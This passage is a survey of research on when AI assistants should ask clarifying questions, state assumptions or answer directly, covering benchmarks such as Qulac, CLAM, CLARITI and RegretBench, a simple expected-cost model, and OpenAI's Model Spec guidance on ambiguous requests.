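Much of the early research concerned search. A voice assistant that reads out one result can't cover several meanings of a query such as "dinosaur", as a page of results can. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi et al., 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset that divides 198 search topics into 762 more specific needs. Crowdworkers wrote clarifying questions for each topic and answered them as a person with each need would, producing over 10,000 question-answer pairs. Researchers could then test a system's questions without recruiting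 users. An idealised system that always picked the best question more than doubled how often the first search result was relevant, after asking a single question. This is an upper bound, because a real system doesn't know in advance which question will help most.

*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes ClariQ, a competition that separated deciding whether to ask from choosing a question. Entrants scored from 1 to 4 how much a request needed clarifying, then picked a question from a bank. In the organisers' example of what to avoid, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the system asks whether they want the opening hours. They don't, so it asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, which happens to be right. Both questions are relevant, but the system is only guessing what the user wants.

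In *CLAM* (December 2022), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar prompted a GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, to judge whether a question was ambiguous, write a clarifying question if it was, and answer after the user replied. They made ambiguous versions of 200 trivia questions by replacing a name or noun, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Another language model, which could see the original question, played the user. A right answer scored 1, or 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification when the question was already clear.

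On this scale, CLAM scored 54.4%, compared with 34.3% for an ordinary prompt and 48.3% for asking every time. Without the penalty, CLAM scored 54.8% and asking every time scored 53.5%, so CLAM's advantage over constant asking came mostly from asking fewer needless questions. The missing information was also easy to spot, since "she" with nobody named is much more noticeable than a missing type of tenancy.

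### Choosing the question

The possible replies to a good question divide the remaining readings as evenly as possible. Suppose a shopper asks "What size is that jacket?" and could equally well mean any of four jackets. The entropy of the reading is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The *information gain* of a question is the mutual information between the reading and the reply, which is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the reply.

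| Question | How the replies divide the jackets | Bits left on average | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it one of the jackets in this shop?" | 4 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Is it the one by the door?" | 1 and 3 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| "Is it on the left or the right?" | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "What is the code on its label?" | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

A question with two possible answers provides at most one bit of information, which it does when either answer rules out half the readings. Two such questions would identify the jacket. Asking for the code would identify it in one question, but only if the shopper can read the label. The question about elephants at the zoo is like the one about the door because a "no" rules out only one reading.

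If all four jackets are the same size, the shopper doesn't need to answer any question at all. It can therefore be better to measure uncertainty about the answer than about the reading. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, did this in August for open-domain requests such as "Recommend some coffee shops". Their procedure for building training examples works as follows:

1. Five different language models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.
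2. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts as a vote for asking. A reasoning model also judges whether the request is complete, and another model settles any disagreement.
3. If the request needs clarifying, a model writes three questions about different missing facts and simulates the user's reply to each.
4. The five models answer again with each reply added, and the program keeps the question that lowered the entropy most.

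With natural logarithms, one dissenting answer among five gives an entropy of 0.50, which is enough to produce a vote to ask. The second judgement is therefore important, because answers also differ when a model lacks the relevant facts. The gain in step 4 is less reliable than the gains in the table, because it uses one simulated reply instead of averaging over all possible replies. For example, "Is it the one by the door?" would appear to gain two bits if the simulated shopper happened to say yes.

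Choosing questions by information gain still helped considerably. Yang and colleagues trained one model on questions chosen this way and another on questions chosen without using information gain. A separate model judged that more of the first model's questions were about the right kind of missing fact, by 55% to 43% on the first of three test sets, 72% to 51% on the second and 62% to 45% on the third. The two models' scores for asking at the right times differed by less than five percentage points.

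CLAIM's final model, which has 8 billion parameters, was also trained with reinforcement learning. It correctly decided whether to ask in 65.2% of cases on CLAMBER, the most general of the three test sets. ClariLM, an earlier system, reached 64.2% but needed about 120,000 training examples, compared with CLAIM's 10,000. Qwen3-14B (2025) reached 62.3% with no special training, so CLAIM improved the choice of question more than the decision to ask.

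### Training on what happens next

Assistants learn partly from people's preferences between replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected that this training discourages clarifying questions, because raters see only the next reply, and a question looks like an unfinished answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), they therefore scored a question by simulating the two turns after it.

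They used Google queries for which annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. After each candidate question, a simulated user replied in line with the answer they wanted, and the model then answered. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and a direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied. If four users wanted different answers, a direct answer could score at most 0.25, while a question that got three of them the answer they wanted would score 0.75. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

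The researchers fine-tuned three base models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that GPT-4 wrote, then trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for how well the answers matched what the users wanted.

| What the model did | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always asked, no preference training | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
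| Always asked, trained on ratings of the question alone | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Always asked, trained on later turns | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| Chose whether to ask, trained on later turns | 24.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |

Models trained on later turns asked better questions than models trained on ratings of the question alone. But both kinds of model always asked a question, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary ratings make assistants ask so rarely.

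Models that could choose whether to ask did so on about 60% of questions and kept only part of the gain. The Llama 2 version agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model was sometimes right to answer an ambiguous question directly, because it couldn't have used the reply to a clarifying question. It was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer was enough (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random).

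Asking also raised Llama 3's score on *unambiguous* questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. This may be partly because the simulated user knew the target answer, unlike a real user who needs to ask. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have given useful hints.

### Questions that a user can answer

Choosing questions by information gain assumes that the user can answer them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) accounted for this in CLARITI, a model that asks about incomplete software bug reports before a coding agent starts work. They first compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones. People who report a bug can usually respond to "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed), but not to "What is the middleware execution order?"

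They also had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each of 500 bug reports, and tested the agent on 700 of these, chosen at random. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete reports. Details of the error were the best predictor of success, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, although the evidence for this ranking was weak.

CLARITI's training reward is the average of four scores for each set of questions:

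- non-redundancy, the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- diversity, the share that are neither generic nor repetitive
- answerability, the share whose answers appear in the complete report
- relevance, the average weight of the information requested, from 0.34 for error details down to 0.065 for outside references

A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no credit. Without this rule, a model could score well on answerability by asking for information already in the report.

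The researchers trained Qwen3-8B (2025) to imitate 3,000 examples and used another 1,000 for reinforcement learning. They tested it on 250 incomplete reports from different software projects. GPT-5 (2025) played the user and could see the complete reports.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano (2025) | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
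| GPT-5 (2025) | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI (2026) | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. Their success rates differed by only three tasks out of 250, so the main result is the reduction in questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also report that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate with complete reports. The agent reached 54% of that rate without asking anything, so CLARITI's questions closed about three-quarters of the remaining gap.

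Removing the answerability score from training lowered success to 24.4%, and removing relevance lowered it to 32.0%. The researchers' explanation is that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model that had only imitated examples asked a slightly larger share of answerable questions than CLARITI (38.2%) and still solved only 24.2% of the tasks. It asked 1.5 questions per task, so it may have gathered too little information. More than six in ten of CLARITI's questions asked for something the report already said or something the complete version didn't contain.

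### Separating the decision from the writing

If one model both writes questions and decides when to ask them, training its decisions can also change how it writes. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, November 2026) separates the two tasks in BACE, a system for identifying which item a shopper means. At each turn, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B (2024) with fixed weights writes a possible question and a possible answer. A small trained component, the chooser, estimates the value of each and picks one.

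The chooser gets +1 for naming the right item, −1 for naming a wrong one and −0.1 for each question, and can ask at most three. If two jackets remain, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that tells them apart and then naming the right one earns 0.9. The chooser also receives a list of the items that fit the replies so far.

The data came from 11,082 moments in a collection of shopping dialogues. About two-thirds of these moments needed no question. For each of the others, the number of questions needed was the number asked by an idealised questioner that knew the right item and always asked about the feature that best divided the candidates. The frozen model had learned to imitate this questioner, partly from 18,600 extra examples, most of which needed two or three questions.

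On 2,483 test cases, the original Qwen model earned a lower reward than a policy of never asking (0.486 against 0.584). It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and didn't ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. Many of its questions were offers to add an item to the basket. Imitation alone raised the reward to 0.938, and BACE reached 0.940.

BACE has a clearer advantage over other reinforcement learning methods. In cases that needed two questions, it asked exactly two and named the right item 85.3% of the time. GRPO and ArCHer, which also update the model that does the writing, did so 66.0% and 62.3% of the time. Imitation scored 85.9%. In the 48 cases that needed three or more questions, BACE led imitation by 56.2% to 47.9%, but that is a difference of only about four cases.

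Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that over 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained. That rule works because the system receives the list of candidates and the shopper always replies accurately, whereas a tenant's question comes with no list of candidates.

### Vague, contradictory and unwilling users

Real users often reply less helpfully than simulated ones. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang et al., 2025) tests how models cope, using 6,120 short conversations written to cover six types of user. After the user's reply, the model should answer if the user was precise or refused to say more, and normally ask again if the reply was vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for four of the user types and five of the ten models.

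| Model | Precise (answer) | Vague (ask) | Contradictory (ask) | Refuses (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 36.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 48.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 69.2 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 70.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 96.6 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 72.9 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that models answer too soon, but the table shows that models also keep asking when they should answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 85.5% of the users who had refused to say more, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept asking 63.2% of those who had already given a precise reply. Qwen2.5-7B did well with precise and unwilling users mainly because it tended to answer everyone. Much of the variation between models therefore reflects how readily each one asks questions, regardless of what the user has said.

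The study also reports that models get worse as a conversation continues. All ten did worse on the second turn than on the first, but three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on the third. The third turn also leaves out the precise and unwilling users, so the turns aren't directly comparable.

Luo and colleagues' ClarifyAgent has a model track which facts are missing and predict the type of user before it decides whether to ask a question. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 71.2% to 88.4%, and its score with unwilling users from 44.4% to 81.7%. It would probably do less well with real people, because it chooses from the same six user types that were used to generate the test.

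### Asking for a better picture

When an image lacks the necessary information, the user may have to do something instead of stating a fact. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on images of objects that were hidden, blurred, badly cropped or only partly drawn. The models could name the object, abstain or suggest an action that would produce a new image, such as moving whatever was in the way.

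The models identified 79.8% of the objects when the images were clear, but about 17.5% when they had to ask for help first. With objects hidden behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%, and GPT-5.2 (2025) got none right. The researchers had removed images that models could often guess from the first view, so these figures describe cases where help mattered.

Some models that seemed good at requesting help were just unlikely to abstain. When De Min and colleagues replaced useful suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch, one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose the irrelevant suggestions more often than it had chosen the useful ones (49% against 37%). Adding hints about what to request raised average accuracy to only 25.8%, and in 16% of cases the models kept requesting help until they ran out of turns.

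Reinforcement learning worked better. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, and a fixed amount *r* for a valid request for help. A model that is right with probability *p* gets an average reward of *p* by answering, so requesting help is better whenever *p* is below *r*. With *r* at 0.5, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) rose from 11.0% to 37.4%, and it improved on types of images it had not been trained on. With *r* at 1, answering could never bring a higher reward than asking, and the model made about 15 requests per image and rarely answered correctly.

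### What a question leaves unsaid

When a model asks a tenant "Which country is the flat in?", the tenant learns that the answer depends on the country, but not which country the model would otherwise have assumed. If the tenant replies "England" and the model answers "two months", that answer still rests on several inferred premises, such as the type of tenancy and the notice clause, which the question did not mention. The tenant may be less likely to suspect them than if the model had asked nothing, because a model that asks for one fact seems to have asked for everything it needed.

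If a request lacks four facts and each has two equally likely values, there are 16 combinations and four bits of uncertainty. The answer to a question about one fact removes one bit. A model could ask about the others in turn, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in their Harvard study that models usually underestimated how many facts were missing. CLAIM's model asks about only one missing fact, even if a request lacks several.

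A question can also reveal a premise by taking it for granted. "Is your tenancy rolling or fixed?" presupposes that the user is the tenant, so a landlord would notice and could object. But this works only for premises the wording depends on, and that question would not prompt a tenant to check the notice clause.

The tests in these studies score the question, the decision to ask or the final result. None of them checks whether the answer after a question states the premises the model is still assuming, so a model could get full marks without disclosing them. ClarifyAgent's design allows such statements, with wording like "If you mean X", but its evaluation covered only the choice between asking and answering. Once the tenant has said "England", the model could reply "Two months if you rent privately, unless your agreement sets a shorter period", which uses the tenant's answer and discloses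 two premises the model didn't ask about.

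## Choosing between answering, stating an assumption and asking

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply is likely to save the user more trouble than the question causes. Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time, but it helps only if the user reads the assumption and notices when it is wrong. A simple model of the expected trouble from each option shows when it is best to answer directly, state an assumption or ask.

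### The expected cost of each reply

Let *p* be the chance that the inferred premise is wrong. The other quantities are:

- *W*, the cost to the user of an error that nobody corrects
- *q*, the cost of answering a question, including the wait
- *r*, the cost of reading a stated assumption
- *d*, the chance that a user who is told the assumption spots the error
- *c*, the cost of correcting an error the user has spotted

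The expected costs are then:

- silent answer: *pW*
- stated assumption: *r* + *p*(*dc* + (1 − *d*)*W*)
- clarifying question: *q*

Answering without stating the premise causes no loss if the premise is right and a loss of *W* if it is wrong. Stating the assumption always takes the user some time to read. If the assumption is wrong, the further loss is *c* if the user spots the error and *W* if they miss it. Asking a question causes the same loss whatever premise the model would have assumed, provided the user can answer the question and the model then gets the answer right.

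Stating an assumption therefore has a lower expected loss than staying silent when *p* is above *r*/(*d*(*W* − *c*)), and asking has a lower expected loss than stating when *p* is above (*q* − *r*)/(*dc* + (1 − *d*)*W*).

For example, let *W* = 10, *q* = 1, *r* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, so that an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as having to answer a question. These values are made up, and only their ratios matter.

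| Chance that the premise is wrong | Silent answer | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.60 | 1 |

Answering without stating the assumption has the lowest loss when *p* is below about 0.03. Stating the assumption has the lowest loss when *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.29, and asking does when *p* is higher.

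A model can rarely estimate *p* with any accuracy, which is another reason to state the assumption. Suppose *p* could be 0.02 or 0.30. Staying silent loses 2.00 more than the best choice if *p* is 0.30, and asking loses 0.80 more if *p* is 0.02. Stating the assumption loses at most 0.06 more in either case.

These results depend on users noticing the error and being able to correct it. The next table changes one or two values at a time.

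| Change | Silence is cheapest | Stating is cheapest | Asking is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.29 | above 0.29 |
| Users spot every error (*d* = 1) | below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| Users spot half of errors (*d* = 0.5) | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.15 | above 0.15 |
| Users spot a fifth of errors (*d* = 0.2) | below 0.10 | never | above 0.10 |
| Errors are irreversible (*c* = *W* = 10) | below 0.10 | never | above 0.10 |
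| Errors are irreversible and ten times as costly (*c* = *W* = 100) | below 0.01 | never | above 0.01 |
| Questions cost three times as much (*q* = 3) | below 0.03 | above 0.03 | never |

If users seldom read assumptions, stating them is never the best choice. With the other values kept at their originals, it is worthwhile only if users spot at least 22% of errors. Stating an assumption is also never the best choice when the user learns of it too late to undo the error, because the disclosure then adds reading time without preventing anything.

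The stakes in the tenancy question are much higher than ten to one. Suppose a wrong answer costs the tenant £900 in unnecessary rent, answering a question or correcting an error takes £1 worth of their time, and reading an assumption takes 20p worth. If tenants spot 80% of errors, asking is cheapest when the chance of an error is above about 0.4%. If a clearer disclosure, such as one that points to the notice clause, raises that share to 99%, asking is cheapest only above about 8%, so a well-worded disclosure can replace many questions.

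The model covers one premise at a time. When several facts are missing, a single sentence can often state all the assumptions, while each separate question takes additional effort.

### Estimating whether a question is worth asking

In practice, a model has to estimate most of these quantities itself. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced a method for this in September. Their procedure, REVOIR, estimates a question's *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before acting. At each turn, it works as follows:

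1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning, which gives the expected value of answering now.
3. It drafts several questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and scores the answers it could give after those replies.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected value of doing so, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is higher than the value of answering now.

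In the earlier example of a rolling or fixed tenancy, answering "two months" without asking has a 0.7 chance of being right. Asking about the type of tenancy first raises that chance to 1, so the question is worth 0.3. The model may be far more uncertain about how much rent the tenant pays, but asking about that is worth nothing because the reply would not change the answer. A method that picks questions by information gain about the user's situation could still choose the question about rent.

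The researchers tested REVOIR on two tasks. The first used the ambiguous questions in CondAmbigQA. One language model played a user who had a particular reading in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. With both Llama 3.1 70B (2024) and GPT-5.4-mini (2026), REVOIR gave more accurate answers than agents that simply reasoned before choosing to ask or answer. It was about as accurate as a version that used information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough, but with GPT-5.4-mini those two versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

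The second task, ADAPT, simulates a household in text. For example, an assistant has to prepare an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. The score is the share of the person's preferences that the result satisfies. With Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences in the prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, which asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, matching a policy of always asking while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

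REVOIR asked few questions on ADAPT because the expected improvement from another question was small. Saving the user's time can't have been the main reason, since the penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1.

Ordinary reasoning agents did not get better at this choice when they reasoned for longer. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing the answer instead of considering whether to ask.

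In one version of the first task, users could correct an answer. REVOIR, running on Llama 3.1 8B (2024), then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This is sensible if corrections are easy and reliable, as they were here, because the simulated user had the intended reading and rejected answers that didn't fit. A tenant who is told "two months" without the assumption behind it can't do that, so the test allows corrections that real users could often make only if the model disclosed its assumption.

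REVOIR also plans only one question ahead. If two facts would change the answer together but neither would alone, it assigns no value to asking about either. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but no real users took part in the conversations.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much effort a model demanded from the user. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, addressed this in July with RegretBench. It gives each conversation a reward:

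reward = *U* − λ*N* − penalties

*U* is 1 if the model ends up with the meaning the user intended and 0 otherwise, *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote, and λ is a fixed weight. The model is penalized for asking a question that doesn't help separate the possible meanings, asking again after the meaning is clear, or failing to answer within the five-question limit. It is also penalized when the simulated user is vague or contradictory, even though that may not be the model's fault.

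*Regret* is the difference between this reward and that of a reference program that knows the possible meanings and which questions separate them. To compare questions of different difficulty, the researchers divide it by the most that asking could add:

normalised regret = (*R*<sub>ref</sub> − *R*<sub>model</sub>) / (*R*<sub>ref</sub> − *R*<sub>base</sub>)

Here *R*<sub>base</sub> is the reward for the best immediate answer. If the rewards are 0.9 for the reference program, 0.4 for the best immediate answer and 0.65 for the model, the normalised regret is 0.5, so the model achieved half of the possible gain. A value above 1 means the model would have done better to answer immediately.

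The table shows six of the 16 configurations that the researchers tested on factual questions with a cooperative simulated user.

| Model | Right meaning | Average questions | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off (2026) | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
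| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 (2026) | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and earned a third less. K2-V2 almost never asked and was right less than half as often as Gemini.

K2Think V2 came last mostly because it wrote at great length. It asked about three times as many questions as Gemini, but its token cost was 33 times as high. Long outputs may be expensive for whoever pays for the tokens, but they don't necessarily waste the user's time. Ta and colleagues don't give the value of λ, so readers can't work out how the order would change if length counted for less.

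On 377 product searches, none of three models did clearly better by asking questions than it would have by recommending a product immediately. Normalised regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick (2025), 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash (2026) and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast (2025).

### Counting wrong assumptions and needless questions

A single reward combines the harm from wrong guesses with the annoyance of needless questions. In November, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, counted them separately. Each simulated user has a set *F* of facts that determine what they want, and reveals a fact only if the model asks about it or gives an answer that conflicts with it. Let *A*(*t*, *x*) be 1 if the user reveals fact *x* at turn *t*, and *Q*(*t*, *x*) be 1 if the model asks about *x* at that turn. Both are otherwise 0. The three counts are:

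- wrong assumptions: the sum of *A*(*t*, *x*) over facts in *F* for which *Q*(*t*, *x*) = 0
- repeated questions: the sum of *Q*(*t*, *x*) over anything the model had already asked about or the user had already revealed
- irrelevant questions: the sum over turns of *n*(*t*) / *I*<sup>1 − *k*(*t*)/|*F*|</sup>

In the last formula, *n*(*t*) is the number of questions at turn *t* about things outside *F*, *I* is the number of plausible readings, and *k*(*t*) is the number of facts in *F* settled so far. Three missing facts with two possible values each give eight readings. The penalty for an irrelevant question is then 1/8 at the start, 1/4 after one fact is settled, 1/2 after two and 1 after all three. Because the penalty starts low, the model has more freedom to explore early in the conversation.

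A conversation is *clean* if all three counts are zero. Without instructions about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 (2026) had the highest share of clean conversations on AmbigQA questions, at 31.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) at 30.5%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) at 23.4% and Phi-4 (2024) at 21.5%. Opus had the highest share on database queries (37.6%), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on chart requests (19.9%). All four models usually answered immediately, so they often made wrong assumptions and rarely asked needless questions.

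The next table shows how GPT-5.4's behaviour on AmbigQA changed with its instructions. The counts are averages per conversation.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

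Telling the model to ask removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions but lengthened conversations from 1.9 turns to 4.2. In one typical failure, the model kept asking for finer versions of a distinction the user had already settled. The same instruction worked better for charts, where it raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%, perhaps because the data table limits what there is to ask about.

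The detailed guidance came from an automated review that looked for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. This guidance produced more clean conversations than any alternative on all three tasks, although the reviewed conversations came from the same datasets as the test conversations.

Asking more questions did little for accuracy because the simulated user corrected wrong assumptions anyway. In the cost model, this corresponds to *d* = 1, where asking is the best option only when *p* is above 0.80. The scoring also treats stated and unstated wrong assumptions the same, and Dutta and colleagues count a conditional answer as several assumptions. Training a model on these scores would not reward it for disclosing its assumptions.

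### Do people check less after answering questions?

Both the cost model and the simulations depend on a realistic estimate of how often people catch errors. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) provides some evidence from a November experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a dinner. Half received a recommendation directly, and the rest first answered two questions about their preferences.

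Each participant received one recommendation that met all the requirements in their written brief and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the brief for the smart lock required installation within a week. If a participant told the assistant they wanted to install the lock themselves, a faulty recommendation suggested a suitable lock but gave a two-week timeline.

| Measure | Without questions | With questions | Statistically significant |
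|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the reply (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty replies whose error the participant named | 38% | 30% | No |

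Answering questions made people more satisfied and less careful. They accepted more replies, and some of this increase was justified because the replies now matched their preferences. But they also accepted more faulty replies, so the questions gave some of them false reassurance.

The effect was concentrated on the topics that the questions covered. Participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 57% of cases when they were asked no questions, 59% when the questions were about other topics, and 72% when one was about the paragraph's topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a topic they have discussed is settled, or that a paragraph reflecting their own choice may look more carefully considered. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

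This suggests that after a model asks "Is your tenancy rolling or fixed?", a tenant may be less likely to check the notice clause, which seems to belong to the same topic, but about as likely as before to question an assumption about something else. The comparison is imperfect because participants could check the replies against their written brief, while the tenant has nothing to check an undisclosed premise against.

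The harm from false reassurance depends on the stakes. Participants named 37% of errors on topics that the assistant had not asked about and 23% on topics that it had. Suppose that a question leaves a related premise undisclosed, and that premise has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the question lowers the user's chance of catching that error by the same 14 points, it adds 0.1 × 0.14 × (*W* − *c*) to the expected loss from asking. This addition is about 0.13 when *W* is 10. When *W* is 100, it is about 1.4, which is more than the loss from the question itself.

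The results also suggest that the illustration's *d* of 0.8 may be too high. If users spot only 38% of errors, as participants did without questions, stating an assumption has the lowest expected loss only when *p* is between about 0.06 and 0.12. However, the reply didn't point out the errors in the 38% figure, so users should catch more when an assumption is clearly disclosed. The participants also had no personal stake in the plans, and people may check more carefully when their own money is involved.

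### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, describes the same trade-off in words. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from context or reliable sources, then usually attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. The exceptions are when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. This instruction is a *guideline*, the lowest level of authority in the document, so a developer or user can override it even implicitly.

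The examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

| Request | What the assistant should do | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another one | Asking which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or use what it remembers about the user | Guessing a team without any context |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about tone and memories | Writing a generic card |
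| Translating Python into JavaScript, with code as the only output | State the assumed environment in a code comment | Asking which environment |

The cost model is one way to explain why Rochester and the Giants are treated differently. Guessing Rochester, New York, is probably right for most people who ask about colleges, while guessing among three well-known teams is wrong much more often. The JavaScript example shows that a model can disclose an assumption even when its instructions leave no room for conversation.

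OpenAI's section on uncertainty also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The illustration gives the same order, with penalties of 0, 0.2, 1, 3 and 10, if a question replaces "no answer" and a stated assumption replaces a hedge. But a model that doesn't know whether its answer is right can't choose a reply from the ranking alone. It also needs the probability of each outcome and the size of each penalty.

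OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates to the *Model Spec*, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

The company's advice to developers favours assumptions more strongly. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who don't want this, the guide provides a prompt that tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. Another prompt limits clarifying questions to a few cases, such as a significant change in the task's scope or a decision that only the user can make.

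This is reasonable advice for long tasks because, in the cost model, "reversible" keeps *c* low and "state them" gives the user a chance to spot the error. However, the same prompt instructs the model not to second-guess itself, which might make it less likely to identify its assumptions.

The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. This lowers *q*, because much of the disadvantage of asking a question during a long task is the time the model spends waiting.

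It isn't clear how well models follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports overall compliance with the *Model Spec* of 72% for GPT-4o (2024), 89% for GPT-5 Thinking (2025) and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026). It gives results for the document's main sections but no separate score for stating assumptions or asking questions. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' rules, with each developer's model as the judge. Anthropic's models scored 82% on the 2023 version of its constitution, the principles it uses to train Claude, while OpenAI's models scored 76% and Google's 64% on their own companies' rules. Those averages cover dozens of rules about many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still often answer without stating its assumptions.

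### How often a model should ask

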